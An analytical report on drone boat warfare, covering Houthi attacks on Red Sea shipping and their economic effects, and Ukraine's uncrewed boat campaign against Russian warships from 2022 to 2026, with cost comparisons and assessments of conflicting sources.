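Their first success came on June 12, 2024, against the *Tutor*, a bulk carrier about 67 nautical miles southwest of the port of Hodeidah. A drone boat hit the stern and flooded the engine room, and a missile also struck the ship. One Filipino sailor died. The rest of the crew abandoned the *Tutor*, which sank six days later.

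A hit on the engine room lets in water and leaves the ship adrift. Finding and hitting a moving ship was the hardest part of the Houthis' task, so a single drone boat that disabled the engine could make the rest of the attack much easier.

In July 2025 the Houthis combined drone boats with gunmen. On July 6, men in small boats fired rifles and rocket-propelled grenades at the bulk carrier *Magic Seas*, and drone boats then rammed it. The crew escaped on a passing merchant ship. Houthi boarders set explosives on the abandoned *Magic Seas* and filmed it sinking.

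The next day they attacked the *Eternity C*, another bulk carrier, as it returned from delivering aid to Somalia. They used drone boats, aerial drones and rocket-propelled grenades, and the attack continued into July 8. The ship sank soon afterwards. Of the 25 people aboard, four died or are presumed dead. The Houthis captured 11 others and held them until December.

The gunmen probably made the drone boats more effective, since guards have little chance of stopping a drone boat while under fire. With boarders involved, the first explosions also did not have to sink the ship. The drone boats were therefore not solely responsible for these sinkings, and a ship can survive a hit from one, as the tanker *Cordelia Moon* did in October 2024.

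The attackers also had plenty of time, because nobody drove off the boats around the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*. When four Houthi boats tried to board the container ship *Maersk Hangzhou* on December 31, 2023, US Navy helicopters sank three of them and killed ten men, and the ship escaped. The two later attacks would quite possibly have failed against escorted ships, and they are weak evidence of what drone boats could do to a destroyer.

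### Why the traffic stayed away

Two days after the helicopters saved the *Maersk Hangzhou*, Maersk stopped sending ships through the Red Sea. Other companies did the same, and by March 2024 more than 2,000 ships had taken the longer route around Africa. Traffic through the Bab el-Mandeb, the strait at the southern end of the Red Sea, fell from about 75 ships a day before the attacks to about 31 a day from January 2024.

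The odds of losing a ship were low. At 31 ships a day, there were about 21,000 passages between November 2023 and September 2025. If the Houthis attacked 178 ships, fewer than 1 in 100 passages led to an attack and about 1 in 5,000 to a sinking. This estimate is rough because some attacks took place elsewhere and the owners whose ships were in most danger had often stopped sending them through.

Ships that the Houthis linked to Israel, the United States or Britain faced a higher risk, but other ships could not be sure they were safe. For example, the Houthis called the *Cordelia Moon* British, although The Washington Institute reported that it was associated with an Indian company.

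Even a small risk of attack is expensive to insure on a large ship. War-risk insurance rose from less than 0.1% of a ship's value per voyage to roughly 0.7–1% in early 2024. For a $50 million ship, 1% is $500,000 per voyage. The price of sending a container from Shanghai to Rotterdam roughly tripled between late December 2023 and late January 2024, largely because the detour kept ships busy for longer.

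The destroyers could defend themselves but could not restore the route, because shipowners could avoid the danger by paying for more fuel and more days at sea. To bring them back, a navy has to make the strait almost as safe as it was before the attacks, which takes more than shooting down most of the missiles.

RUSI adds that the Houthis live beside the shipping lane and can choose when to attack, while the defenders have to be there all the time but must leave to reload. It concluded that only an end to the attacks would lower insurance costs and shorten the routes, and thought the Houthis were unlikely to stop just because their strikes were failing. ACLED similarly says the Houthis need only a few "golden shots" to keep shipping companies worried.

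### The US bombing campaign of March to May 2025

On March 15, 2025, the United States began a much heavier bombing campaign, Operation Rough Rider. President Trump said the strikes were hitting Houthi bases, leaders and missile defenses to protect American shipping and restore freedom of navigation. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in just over seven weeks.

The campaign cost over $750 million, more than the Navy had spent on ship-launched interceptors against the Houthis in the previous 15 months. The Houthis shot down seven MQ-9 Reaper drones, and the carrier *Harry S. Truman* lost two Super Hornets overboard in accidents. The monitoring group Airwars counted 224 civilian deaths from the strikes.

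Oman brokered a truce on May 6, 2025. The United States stopped bombing the Houthis, who agreed not to attack American ships. Trump called this a Houthi surrender. Yeni Yemen reports that the Houthis called the agreement a "side note" and promised to keep attacking Israel.

The truce protected American ships but did not reopen the route. Two months later, the Houthis sank the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C* within days of each other. In January, before the bombing began, the Houthis had announced a halt to most attacks on merchant ships, so the quiet spring that followed does not show that the bombing worked.

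A US strike in March 2025 reportedly killed the head of the Houthis' missile and drone unit, whose death the group announced that December. But ACLED, which recorded 774 airstrike events between January 2024 and the truce, concluded that the strikes had not fully degraded the Houthis' long-range weapons. A missile hit the cargo ship *Minervagracht* in the Gulf of Aden on September 29, 2025. The attacks on shipping stopped after a ceasefire in Gaza took effect on October 10, which suggests that the Houthis stopped more for political reasons than because of their losses.

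### The embargo on Saudi shipping

The Houthis fired at Israel during the war with Iran that began in February 2026, but at first they left shipping alone. After Saudi Arabia and its Yemeni allies attacked Sanaa's airport on July 13 to stop an Iranian plane from landing, the Houthis declared an immediate ban on Saudi shipping on July 20 (Mostafa, 2026, *Houthis announce ‘maritime ban’ on Saudi Arabia in retaliation for Yemen blockade*).

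Two days later they attacked the tanker *Encelia*. ACLED (2026) recorded this as their first attack on a ship since the *Minervagracht*. Missiles dominate the main incidents that followed:

| Date in 2026 | Target | Reported weapon | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 22 | Tanker *Encelia* | Missiles and drones | Saudi state news agency confirmed a hit |
| Reported July 28 | Tanker *NCC Ghazal* | Missiles | Outside security analyst confirmed the attack |
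| August 9–10 | Port of Mokha | Ballistic missiles, aerial drones and a drone boat | Yemeni media |
| August 11 | Cargo ship *Tihamah* | Unknown projectile, then a drone against rescuers | Yemeni officials; no Houthi claim |
| August 17 | Saudi military ship and four escorts | Ballistic missiles | Houthi claim only |
| August 24 | Tanker *Amzan* | Ballistic missile | Owner confirmed an incident |
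| October 4 | Unnamed tanker | Explosions nearby | Ship's operator; no Houthi claim |

It is often clearer that a ship was hit than which weapon hit it. The Houthis claimed to have used ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and drones against two tankers, the *Encelia* and the *Layla*, according to Xinhua's *Yemen's Houthi group claims attack on 2 Saudi oil tankers* (2026). A ship's master in the area reported only an "unknown projectile", and ACLED found no source other than the Houthis for a hit on the *Layla*.

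The attack on the tanker *Amzan* is the most surprising because of its range. MarineLink's *Houthis Attacked Vessel Offshore Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that a projectile struck the ship 63 nautical miles west of the Saudi oil port of Yanbu. That is around 1,000 kilometers from Houthi territory, far beyond the distances that impressed the Combating Terrorism Center in 2024. If the projectile was a ballistic missile, Houthi targeting had improved greatly, or perhaps the tanker was barely moving. The Houthis may also have used another weapon. In earlier long-range attacks, the center thought, a vessel had probably shadowed the target and sent corrections to a long-range drone.

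The deadliest of these attacks hit the *Tihamah*, which at 63 meters long was one of the smallest ships targeted. It had left the government-held port of Mokha and was anchored near the strait. The attack killed four of its crew, and a drone injured three coastguards who came to help, according to MarineLink's *Four Killed in Houthi-Backed Red Sea Attack* (2026). Yemeni authorities later raised the death toll to six, including two fighters allied with the government.

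The claim about the Saudi military ship needs more caution. The Jerusalem Post's *Houthis claim missile attack on Saudi ship in Red Sea* reports that on August 17 the Houthis said their ballistic missiles had set the ship completely on fire and sunk several of its escorts. If the claim is true, this would be their most serious attack on a Saudi warship since the attack on the *Al Madinah* in 2017. But Saudi Arabia did not immediately confirm it, and sinking several small escorts with a few ballistic missiles would take extraordinary accuracy unless the escorts were stationary and close together.

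The Houthis' own totals are hard to follow. On August 5, Gulf News' *Yemen's Houthis claim attacks on two Saudi oil tankers* counted the two tankers claimed that day as the eighth and ninth. Two weeks later, the Houthis said they had targeted eight in all and turned back 48 others, according to Xinhua's *Houthis claim 8 Saudi tankers targeted in month-long maritime operations* (2026).

The embargo reduced traffic anyway. About 32 ships a day passed through the strait in early August, down from 50 before the embargo, according to figures from the data company Kpler cited by MarineLink. (These do not match the earlier figure of 31 a day, probably because the two counts include different ships.) A drop of 18 ships a day is more than 500 a month, and the Houthis claimed to have turned back only 48 tankers, so most of the missing ships' operators had presumably decided to avoid the strait.

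### The struggle for the Bab el-Mandeb

Drone boats did a lot of damage in 2024 and 2025 but hardly appear in the 2026 attacks. Distance may be one reason, since a pilot would have to take a Houthi boat most of the way to Yanbu.

On land, however, the Houthis were moving closer to the shipping lane. In September they captured Mokha and pushed government forces back toward the Bab el-Mandeb strait. The Jerusalem Post's *Houthi advance toward Aden threatens Saudi Arabia, global shipping* reports that those forces left the strait area too on November 15. The government called this a tactical move to protect the southern port of Aden. By November 20 the Houthis had seized Yemen's Red Sea coast, according to gCaptain's *Houthis Order Ships to Leave Saudi Red Sea Ports After Hodeidah Airstrikes* (2026).

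Holding that coast could largely solve the targeting problem that RUSI identified. The strait is about 30 kilometers wide, so observers on shore can see many of the ships directly. A Houthi Toofan-2 drone boat at full speed could reach the middle in about 12 minutes, leaving an escort little time to respond.

So far the Houthis have mostly limited their attacks to ships they link with Saudi Arabia or the Yemeni government. In The Maritime Executive's *Tanker Reports Attack South of Bab el-Mandeb*, Martin Kelly of the security firm EOS Risk Group warned that the Houthis have tended to widen their targets when fighting escalates. On November 20 the Houthis told all shipping companies to take their ships out of Saudi Arabia's Red Sea ports. They later claimed a strike on Jeddah, but Saudi Arabia had not confirmed any damage or port closures by November 30, according to The DeepDraft's *Houthis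 Order Ships Out of Saudi Red Sea Ports* (2026).

That same day, the Houthis announced a ceasefire proposal to Saudi Arabia, sent through Oman. They offered to lift their restrictions on Saudi ports and airports if Saudi Arabia ended its blockade of Yemen's (DeCamp, 2026, *Yemen’s Ansar Allah Offers Saudi Arabia Ceasefire Proposal Through Oman*).

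## Ukrainian drone boats against the Russian Black Sea Fleet, 2022 to 2026

When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine scuttled its only frigate to keep Russian troops from capturing it. In April, two Neptune missiles fired from the Ukrainian coast sank the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Neptunes and donated Harpoon missiles then forced Russian warships away from the waters off Odesa. But the Neptune had a range of only about 280 kilometers, and the fleet kept firing cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities from farther away.

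Ukraine built drone boats to reach the Black Sea Fleet's ships. Turkey had closed the straits into the Black Sea to both sides' warships, so Russia could not send replacements for any ships it lost.

Two intelligence agencies, rather than the navy, carried out most of the known attacks. Group 13, a special unit of military intelligence (GUR), operates the Magura boats. The security service (SBU) has the larger Sea Baby. The specifications below come from the Snake Island Institute, a Ukrainian research group that wrote its history of the campaign with the units that fought in it.

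| Boat | Agency | Explosive or payload | Price | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magura V5 | GUR | up to 320 kg | about $273,000 | Ramming ships at sea |
| Magura V7 | GUR | up to 650 kg | — | Firing air-to-air missiles |
| Sea Baby (2023) | SBU | 850 kg | $220,000–250,000 | Ramming ships and bridges, laying mines |
| Sea Baby (2024–25) | SBU | up to 1,000 kg | similar or slightly higher | Also carries rockets, machine guns or small drones |
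| Mamai | SBU | 450 kg | — | Ramming ships |

In Ukrainska Pravda's *The war at sea rages on*, the commander of Group 13, who goes by "Thirteen", puts the market price of a Magura V5 at about $250,000. He says his unit pays much less but doesn't give the figure.

### The raid on Sevastopol, October 2022

Ukraine's first drone boat mission failed when five prototypes, each carrying 108 kilograms of TNT, lost their Starlink satellite link about an hour from the target. Only two came back. In September 2022 a Ukrainian boat washed ashore near Sevastopol, the fleet's main base, giving the Russians some warning of what Ukraine was building. They laid an extra barrier inside the bay and added a pen for trained dolphins, but they often left the boom across the harbor entrance open and kept mooring warships side by side.

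Before dawn on October 29, Ukraine attacked the base with drone boats and aerial drones together. The Snake Island Institute gives seven boats and nine aerial drones in one passage, but nine boats and seven aerial drones in another. One boat hit the frigate *Admiral Makarov* outside the harbor, despite fire from a helicopter and heavy machine guns. Others entered the bay while the aerial drones distracted the defenders. In the confusion, Russian shore batteries fired on the *Makarov*.

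The raid sank no warships. The institute says the boats hit the *Makarov* and a minesweeper and slightly damaged two other frigates, while Russia admitted only minor damage to the minesweeper. The institute's cost ratio of more than 235 to 1 is unreliable. It suggests repairing one frigate could have cost $450–500 million, which is its own figure for replacing the whole ship. It also prices the attacking boats as Magura V5s, although its timeline of boat designs lists the raid under an earlier type.

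The raid had more effect on how the fleet behaved. Ships moved deeper into the bays, and by April 2023 Sevastopol harbor had six lines of booms. Crews also painted the bows and sterns of some ships dark so the ships would look shorter through a drone boat's camera.

### Too few boats at a time

Ukraine's attacks on ships at sea in the first half of 2023 mostly failed. In May, three boats attacked the intelligence ship *Ivan Khurs*. The Russians destroyed two, and the third exploded without doing critical damage, if it hit the ship at all. By June, Ukraine had lost between 16 and 24 boats and had not sunk a warship with any of them.

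Kyrylo Budanov, then the head of the GUR, said the hardest part was working out tactics, not technology. His people found attacks much more effective at night and with at least five or six boats. Rear Admiral Mike Mattis, who led the US Navy's support for Ukraine at sea, similarly said that the early attacks failed to sink ships because they used too few boats. He was speaking at an event published as CSIS's *Maritime Domain Lessons from Russia-Ukraine* (2025).

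The SBU did better against targets that could not dodge. In July 2023 two Sea Babies damaged the Crimean Bridge, which had no continuous barrier at the waterline. Russia estimated the repair cost at about $12–15 million. In August a Mamai tore a hole in the landing ship *Olenegorsky Gornyak* near Novorossiysk. The fleet had considered that port, about 675 kilometers from Ukrainian-held shores, out of reach. The ship listed badly, but a tow back to port saved it.

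The SBU also used the boats to lay mines, which required no final attack run. One of its teams tracked ships near Crimea for six weeks, then sent a Sea Baby to lay two mines on their route. One of the mines damaged the missile ship *Samum* in September 2023. The SBU laid another 15 mines in the following weeks. The patrol ship *Pavel Derzhavin* hit two, and a tug that came to rescue it hit another.

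In November, four Maguras got past a barrier of buoys in Vuzka Bay, in western Crimea, and sank two landing craft at their pier. The landing craft were small, but the attack showed that Ukraine could get several drone boats to the same target at once.

### Three sinkings in five weeks

On the night of January 31, 2024, six Magura V5s waited near Lake Donuzlav, in western Crimea, for the *Ivanovets*, a 56-meter missile corvette. Ukrainian intelligence had predicted the ship's patrol route, so the boats did not have to search for it. Most of them moved in from different directions, while a small reserve stayed a couple of kilometers behind.

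The crew spotted the drones late. The ship's AK-630 guns fire about 4,000 rounds a minute and can hit targets up to 5 kilometers away, a distance that takes a Magura almost four minutes to cover. But the crew seems to have aimed them by eye at very short range. The Snake Island Institute gives two conflicting accounts of the defense. In one, the main guns did not fire and the ship failed to speed up. In the other, the crew fired the AK-630s and accelerated. The second account is more convincing about the guns, because the GUR's video shows their barrels glowing from sustained fire.

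The first boat hit the corvette *Ivanovets* near the stern. About 20 seconds later a second boat zigzagged through the gunfire and hit the other side of the stern, and a third hit amidships about ten seconds after that. In the institute's other account, an operator then steered a fourth boat into the hole the third had made. The explosion set off the corvette's anti-ship missiles, and the ship sank stern first. Western observers called it the first confirmed sinking of a warship at sea by drone boats.

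Two weeks later, Group 13 was pursuing a different target when intelligence showed the landing ship *Tsezar Kunikov* sailing toward its boats near Alupka, on Crimea's southern coast. The operators redirected the boats, and up to ten Magura V5s attacked before dawn on February 14. The *Kunikov*'s guns, designed in the 1970s, were poorly suited to hitting several small targets at night.

The crew destroyed the first four boats with small arms. The fifth hit the stern and left the ship unable to move. The next three struck the port side near the stern, and the ninth went in through the hole and exploded virtually inside the hull. The ship rolled onto its side and sank. The tenth boat is unaccounted for.

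The patrol ship *Sergey Kotov* sank on March 5 in the Kerch Strait, between Crimea and the Russian mainland. It was a new type of ship, meant to deal with small attackers, and it had already survived two attacks. Its captain tried to escape by maneuvering among civilian vessels. Five Magura drone boats hit it on the stern and both sides, stopping it and then sinking it. Less is known about when the crew saw the boats or how they fought back.

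In all three attacks, an early hit stopped or slowed the ship, making it a much easier target for the remaining boats. At least two ships took a second charge through a hole an earlier boat had opened. Thirteen calls the first boat a "bully" because it can hit anywhere as long as it starts the fight (Defence Intelligence of Ukraine, *The first drone is a "bully"*, 2024).

The crews had little time to stop the boats. Thirteen says ships' radars typically detect a Magura only a few kilometers away. If detection happens at 3 kilometers, the crew has less than two and a half minutes before a boat at top speed arrives, compared with about 15 minutes if the radar detected it at the horizon. The gaps between hits on the *Ivanovets* were much shorter, so a gun crew that missed one boat had only seconds to deal with the next.

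### What the sinkings cost

Ukrainian sources usually compare a ship's value with the price of the boats that sank it, which is not the same as the exchange ratio. At $250,000 a boat, the sums are:

| Ship | Boats sent | Boats that hit | Cost of boats | Value of ship | Value destroyed per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ivanovets* | 6 | 3 or 4 | $1.5 million | $60–70 million | $40–47 |
| *Tsezar Kunikov* | up to 10 | 5 | $2.5 million | $100–110 million | $40–44 |
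| *Sergey Kotov* | 5 in the last attack | 5 | $1.25 million | — | — |

The ship values come from the Snake Island Institute, which gives no value for the *Kotov*. If it was worth $65 million, about the same as the much smaller *Ivanovets*, Ukraine destroyed $52 worth of ship for each dollar spent on the boats in the last attack. The cost of the two earlier attacks should count too, and if each had also used five boats, the figure would fall to about $17.

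The institute's ratios need checking. It reports $46 of ship value per dollar spent on drone boats for the *Kunikov*, but its prices for the ship and the boats give about $40. It also reports $625 for the *Olenegorsky Gornyak*, which did not sink. The institute valued that landing ship at $300 million, citing a news story about a $300 million submarine. At the institute's $110 million price for the *Kunikov*, a ship of the same class, the figure would be at most $229, and less for a ship that Russia could repair.

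The table includes only successful missions, and even in those about a third of the boats did not hit. Some of these boats may have been reserves that the operators did not need. Ukraine's claim of "nearly 90%" effectiveness in 2025 therefore probably refers to missions rather than individual boats, unless the boats had become much more reliable.

The best public estimate of the failures is in RUSI's *Uncrewed Platforms Have Been Critical to Ukraine’s Success in the Black Sea*, where the naval analyst H I Sutton puts Ukraine's losses at around ten boats for each kill. That is $2.5 million per kill, which lowers the figure for the *Ivanovets* to about $26 and leaves the *Kunikov*'s unchanged. But his count of kills includes landing craft and smaller boats, so Ukraine must have lost more than ten boats for each large warship.

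A harsher test counts the cost of every boat against the three big sinkings. Sutton says Ukraine had built more than 100 boats by then. If it had used up 100, at a cost of $25 million, and achieved nothing except sinking these three ships, worth perhaps $235 million, each dollar would still have destroyed about $9 worth of ship. Ukraine would have broken even if it had used around 940 boats.

These estimates could overstate or understate Ukraine's cost advantage. They leave out the cost of satellite links, intelligence and operators, and the *Ivanovets* and the *Kunikov* were old ships, but Russia could not bring in replacements while the straits were closed. Even with the highest plausible count of failures up to early 2024, Ukraine had a cost advantage, though it was probably closer to 10 or 20 to 1 than to the 40 to 1 that Ukraine advertises.

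### Russian aircraft and barriers

After the third sinking, Russia replaced the commander of the Black Sea Fleet and the head of its navy. The fleet's ships mostly stayed in port, and aircraft took over much of the defense against the drone boats. Be-12 flying boats searched for them, helicopters attacked them with rockets and machine guns, and Su-30 fighters strafed them with cannon.

The distance to Novorossiysk gave patrol aircraft much more time to find a drone boat than a ship's crew, which might have two minutes. A Magura cruises at about 40 kilometers per hour, so the 675-kilometer trip takes about 17 hours. Even in midwinter, part of the trip is in daylight, when the boat and its wake are easier to see.

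Russia's defenses against the boats worked very well at first. Mattis said that boats heading for Novorossiysk or the Kerch Strait had one-tenth the chance of surviving the trip in July 2024 that they had in January. If Ukraine had needed about ten boats for each kill before, it might now need 100, worth $25 million. That would still cost less than the *Ivanovets*, but it would take as many boats as Ukraine was publicly known to have built in the whole war. Stacie Pettyjohn of the Center for a New American Security, who visited Ukraine in October 2024, found that Russian helicopters in particular had stymied the attacks.

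Russia also added barriers at its ports. At the Kerch Strait, it sank ferries and moored lines of barges to protect the bridge, and by March 2024 it had placed four barges at the mouth of Novorossiysk's harbor. Drone boat operators look for the weakest point of a boom and either jump the boat over it at speed or blow up the first boat to clear a path for the others. The attacker may lose only one boat to a barrier, but the explosion also alerts the defenders. Storms keep damaging the booms, and the ships and crews that guard harbors can do little else.

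Withdrawal was the Russian fleet's most effective defense, but also the one that limited its operations most. The move east had begun before the three sinkings. Ship traffic at Sevastopol fell by 18% after the missile strikes of September 2023, and by December many ships had moved to Novorossiysk. From there they could still launch cruise missiles at Ukraine, but they no longer patrolled the western Black Sea.

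### Boats with guns and missiles

Group 13 now had to hunt aircraft as well as ships. It had many ideas for new boats, including minesweepers. In Militarnyi's *Russia has no significant capabilities to use naval drones*, Thirteen says the SBU had already succeeded in that area, so he put his unit's effort into missiles.

The first new type, the Magura V6, carried a machine-gun turret on a catamaran hull, which kept the gun steadier. The SBU put similar turrets on some Sea Babies and used them against Mi-8 helicopters in December 2024. Engineers also adapted the R-73, a Soviet heat-seeking air-to-air missile, for launch from a Magura V5.

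On December 31, 2024, Ukrainian drone boats armed with R-73 missiles attacked Russian Mi-8 helicopters. The Snake Island Institute reports one shot down and another missing, while Ukrainska Pravda reports two shot down and a third damaged. The missing helicopter may be the second one Ukrainska Pravda counts as shot down, but only Ukrainska Pravda reports a damaged one. Both accounts rely largely on statements by the GUR, Ukraine's military intelligence agency. At least one helicopter loss seems well supported, and it was the first time a drone boat had shot down an aircraft.

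Ukraine next used drone boats against faster targets, Su-30 fighter jets. On May 2, 2025, three Magura V7s sailed toward Novorossiysk while two Su-30s patrolled at low altitude. One boat acted as bait, showing enough wake and engine heat to attract the jets. The other two waited along the likely approach, and each shot down a jet with a missile. Ukraine first claimed one Su-30 and later two.

Reports also disagree about the missile. Early reports named the R-73, and others named the AIM-9M, an older version of the American Sidewinder. Budanov later said it was the AIM-9X, a newer version that can lock onto a target well to the side of its launcher. That ability would have helped, because the V7's launch rails do not turn sideways, so the operator has to point the whole boat roughly at the target.

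The Snake Island Institute estimates that the operation cost $2.8 million, for three boats and four missiles, compared with $100 million for two fighters. It had no price for the V7, so it used the V5's. Most of the cost is the missiles, at about $500,000 each. A boat with two of them would cost around $1.3 million, nearly five times as much as a plain Magura. Ukraine can hardly afford to lose ten boats at that price for each success.

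Thirteen says that Russia stopped using helicopters against his boats and that its planes now attack from a distance and usually miss. His unit has an interest in making this claim, but pilots could plausibly have become more careful after losing two fighters. Another GUR unit raids airfields in Crimea to destroy the patrol planes that search for the boats.

Russia has since turned to reconnaissance drones and small attack drones that a pilot steers through an onboard camera. Thirteen calls these effective but not a critical threat. A Sidewinder costs far more than the drone it would shoot down. The boats thus face a smaller version of the US Navy's problem in the Red Sea, and guns are again the cheaper defense.

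The missile boats made it easier for Ukraine to operate at sea, but Ukraine did not repeat its successes of early 2024. The *Kotov* appears to be the last large warship that drone boats have sunk in the Black Sea. Thirteen told reporters that almost no Russian warships were left at sea to attack, because most of the fleet was in Novorossiysk or the Sea of Azov.

### What the boats did and what other weapons did

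Accounts of the campaign often credit drone boats with the whole Russian retreat. Missiles in fact destroyed or disabled several of the most valuable ships:

| Date | Ship | Weapon | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Cruiser *Moskva* | Neptune missiles | At sea | Sunk |
| June 2022 | Tug *Vasily Bekh* | Harpoon missiles | At sea | Sunk |
| August 2023 | Landing ship *Olenegorsky Gornyak* | Drone boat | Off Novorossiysk | Badly damaged |
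| September 2023 | Submarine *Rostov-na-Donu* | Storm Shadow missile | In dry dock | Probably beyond repair |
| November 2023 | Corvette *Askold* | Cruise missiles | In a shipyard | Badly damaged |
| December 2023 | Landing ship *Novocherkassk* | Cruise missiles | In port | Destroyed |
| January–March 2024 | *Ivanovets*, *Tsezar Kunikov*, *Sergey Kotov* | Drone boats | At sea | Sunk |

After 2022, missiles mostly hit ships in port, while drone boats hit ships at sea. A ship at a pier has known coordinates and can't leave before a cruise missile arrives. A moving ship far from Ukraine's coast was much harder to hit with a missile, but drone boats could wait for it on its route. Together, the two weapons put Russian ships at risk both at sea and in Crimean ports.

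European Security & Defence's *Sea drones at war* (2024) concludes that missiles contributed as much as drone boats to Ukraine's main successes. It links the fleet's departure from Sevastopol especially to repeated air attacks. Sutton gives the boats more credit. In his view, only uncrewed boats could have threatened Russian ships throughout the Black Sea, because the land-based missiles had limited range and crewed boats would have been too vulnerable. He thinks even unsuccessful attacks helped push the fleet back.

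The timing suggests that drone boats and other weapons both helped merchant ships use Ukrainian ports without Russia's permission. Those voyages began in mid-2023, months before a drone boat sank a large warship. Mines, coastal missiles and the loss of the *Moskva* had already made the waters near Odesa dangerous for Russian ships. Mattis credits the boats with pushing them back further that summer, when Russia tried to threaten the grain route from positions near the Bosporus. If he is right, the boats achieved one of their most valuable results only by damaging ships and frightening their crews.

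Published totals for the fleet's losses cannot settle the question, because they combine all weapons and define losses differently. Defense One (2024) cites a Ukrainian estimate that missiles and drones had knocked out about a third of the fleet. Mattis said 40% a year later, while the Snake Island Institute says "over 20%" was destroyed or disabled. In *Ships Sunk in the Black Sea During the Russian-Ukrainian War (2022-2025)*, Bosneagu uses a stricter method, counting a ship only when several reliable sources confirm that it sank or was destroyed. This leaves out ships like the *Gornyak* that were out of action for a long time.

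These weapons would have worked much less well without intelligence. Aerial drones helped guide the missiles that sank the *Moskva*, and the boats that sank the *Ivanovets* were waiting on its predicted route. Amyot-Ariya's *One Tool Among Many* describes the drone boats as one part of a wider system for keeping an enemy out of coastal waters. A country that bought the boats without the means to find ships would get much less from them.

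The Russian fleet also kept considerable firepower despite the campaign. On May 2, 2025, the day Ukraine shot down the Su-30s, the Ukrainian navy counted five Russian ships and submarines at sea that together could launch up to 34 Kalibr cruise missiles. The drone boats had ended Russia's control of the western Black Sea but had not stopped the fleet from bombarding Ukrainian cities.

### Russia's attack on the *Simferopol*

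Russia was slow to build its own drone boats. It had less need for them, since Ukraine had few warships to sink and Russia could attack ports with missiles. Its first confirmed success came on August 28, 2025, when a drone boat hit the Ukrainian reconnaissance ship *Simferopol* in the Danube delta. The boat traveled about 25 kilometers up the river, blew a hole in the hull and left the ship lying on its side. One or two crew members died.

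The *Simferopol* was easier to sink than a corvette on patrol because it was a 55-meter ship based on a fishing-boat design, in a river where it had little room to maneuver. Controlling the drone boat may have been the harder part. Some analysts suspected the drone was a modified Katran, a type steered by radio. TWZ's *Russia Just Made Its First Successful Drone Boat Attack* gives the Katran a declared control range of 100–200 kilometers, possibly with relays, which TWZ could not verify.

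The nearest Russian-held coast was about 200 kilometers away, at the edge of that range. Russia may have used a drone overhead to relay the signal, or launched the boat from one of the gas platforms it occupied at sea. Or it may have used another model, the Murena-300S, which has an advertised range of 500 kilometers and what looks like a satellite antenna. In June 2025, Ukrainian intelligence reported that experimental boats of this type had blown up before reaching Ukrainian waters near Odesa.

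The Strategist's *Copying Ukraine, Russia has begun using uncrewed boats at sea* (2026) argues that Russia is learning from its mistakes, as it did earlier with aerial drones. Thirteen acknowledges several successful Russian operations but says Russia still has trouble finding targets. Russian drone boats probably endanger Ukraine's ports and grain ships more than its remaining warships. Mattis had expected Russia to use them against Odesa for this reason.

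### The submarine at Novorossiysk and the losses of 2026

In December 2025 the SBU sent an underwater drone to attack Russian warships in Novorossiysk. It exploded close to a submarine at its berth, but Ukraine and Russia disagree about whether the submarine was damaged.

An explosion that close could have damaged the submarine's rudders or its hull below the waterline, where satellite images would not show it. The pier could also have absorbed most of the blast. Later evidence has not settled which happened. In a September 2026 count of Russian missile carriers, *Long Neptune Strike* (Gossrow, 2026) lists two submarines as crippled but does not name them. One is presumably the *Rostov-na-Donu*, hit in 2023. If the other is the submarine at Novorossiysk, Gossrow has accepted the Ukrainian account but offers no new evidence for it.

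In any case, the attack meant that Russia now had to defend the harbor, its main refuge, against submerged drones as well as boats and missiles. Floating booms and barges are meant to stop boats on the surface, and the helicopters that had stopped so many Maguras would have trouble seeing a submerged drone.

Most of the damage to Russian warships at Novorossiysk in 2026 came from the air. On April 6, aerial drones hit the frigate *Admiral Essen*, which burned for more than 18 hours. In August, Ukraine attacked the base again with several types of drone, including jet-powered ones. Its General Staff claimed hits on four warships, according to BlackSeaNews' *Сили оборони уразили чотири військові кораблі росіян у Новоросійську*. Радіо Свобода's *Після удару по Новоросійську* estimated that Russia lost a third of its missile potential in the Black Sea.

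Ukraine struck the port again on the night of September 9, this time with the Long Neptune, a cruise missile with a larger body and longer range than the one that sank the *Moskva*. The Insider's *Ukraine says it hit three Russian warships in Novorossiysk* (2026) describes a combined missile and drone attack that hit two frigates, the *Admiral Essen* and the *Admiral Makarov*, and a small Buyan-M-class missile ship. Satellite images show moderate to severe damage near the missile launchers on both frigates. They also show that the stern of the smaller ship burned out and partly collapsed.

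The General Staff listed the *Essen*, the landing ship *Pyotr Morgunov* and the minesweeper *Zheleznyakov*, according to The Moscow Times' *Украина заявила о поражении трех военных кораблей в Новороссийске* (2026). Only the *Essen* is on both lists. It had also been on fire in April and taken hits in August, so adding up the ships claimed in each attack would count it three times.

By Gossrow's count, only 8 of the 17 ships and submarines able to launch Kalibrs were still active in the Black Sea and the Caspian after the September attack. Six were out of service because of damage, and three were stuck outside the closed straits. Because his total includes the Caspian, fewer than eight may have been available in the Black Sea. He thinks missiles did far more damage to the frigates than the earlier drone strikes did, as one would expect given the missiles' heavier warheads.

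In early September, Ukrainian drone boats struck the port of Sochi, southeast of Novorossiysk on Russia's Black Sea coast, for the first time (Altman, 2026, *Ukrainian Sea Drones Strike Russian Black Sea Resort Town Of Sochi*). By then Russia had few places left on the Black Sea where its warships were safe, and Ukraine had also begun to attack Russian ships in other seas.

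## Attacks on Russian warships beyond the Black Sea, 2025 to 2026

At dawn on November 22, 2026, Ukrainian drone boats sank the Russian corvette *Merkury* at its berth in Benghazi, a port in eastern Libya more than 1,000 miles from the front in Ukraine. It appears to be the first large Russian warship sunk by drone boats since the *Sergey Kotov* in March 2024. Ukraine had also attacked two smaller corvettes far to the north, the *Grad* on Lake Onega in October 2025 and the *Naro-Fominsk* in the Gulf of Finland on November 11, 2026.

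### The raid on Benghazi

The *Merkury*, a *Steregushchiy*-class corvette, entered service in 2023 and cost an estimated $200 million, according to *How Ukraine destroyed Russian warship from 1,000 miles away* (Cook, 2026). It was 105 meters long and had a crew of about 90. It had eight anti-ship missiles, anti-submarine torpedoes and 12 cells for air-defense missiles, according to *Ukraine’s Campaign Against Russian Naval Assets Far Beyond The Black Sea* (Altman and Rogoway, 2026). Against boats, the crew would have depended mostly on guns. Ships of this class have two AK-630s, the same type of gun that failed to save the *Ivanovets*.

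The corvette had stopped in Benghazi for several days to refuel and resupply while escorting Russian cargo ships home, according to MarineLink's *Ukraine Sinks Russian Warship in Libyan Port* (2026). Satellite images show it at its pier on November 21. Images from the next day show it burning, and then capsized with only the bow above water.

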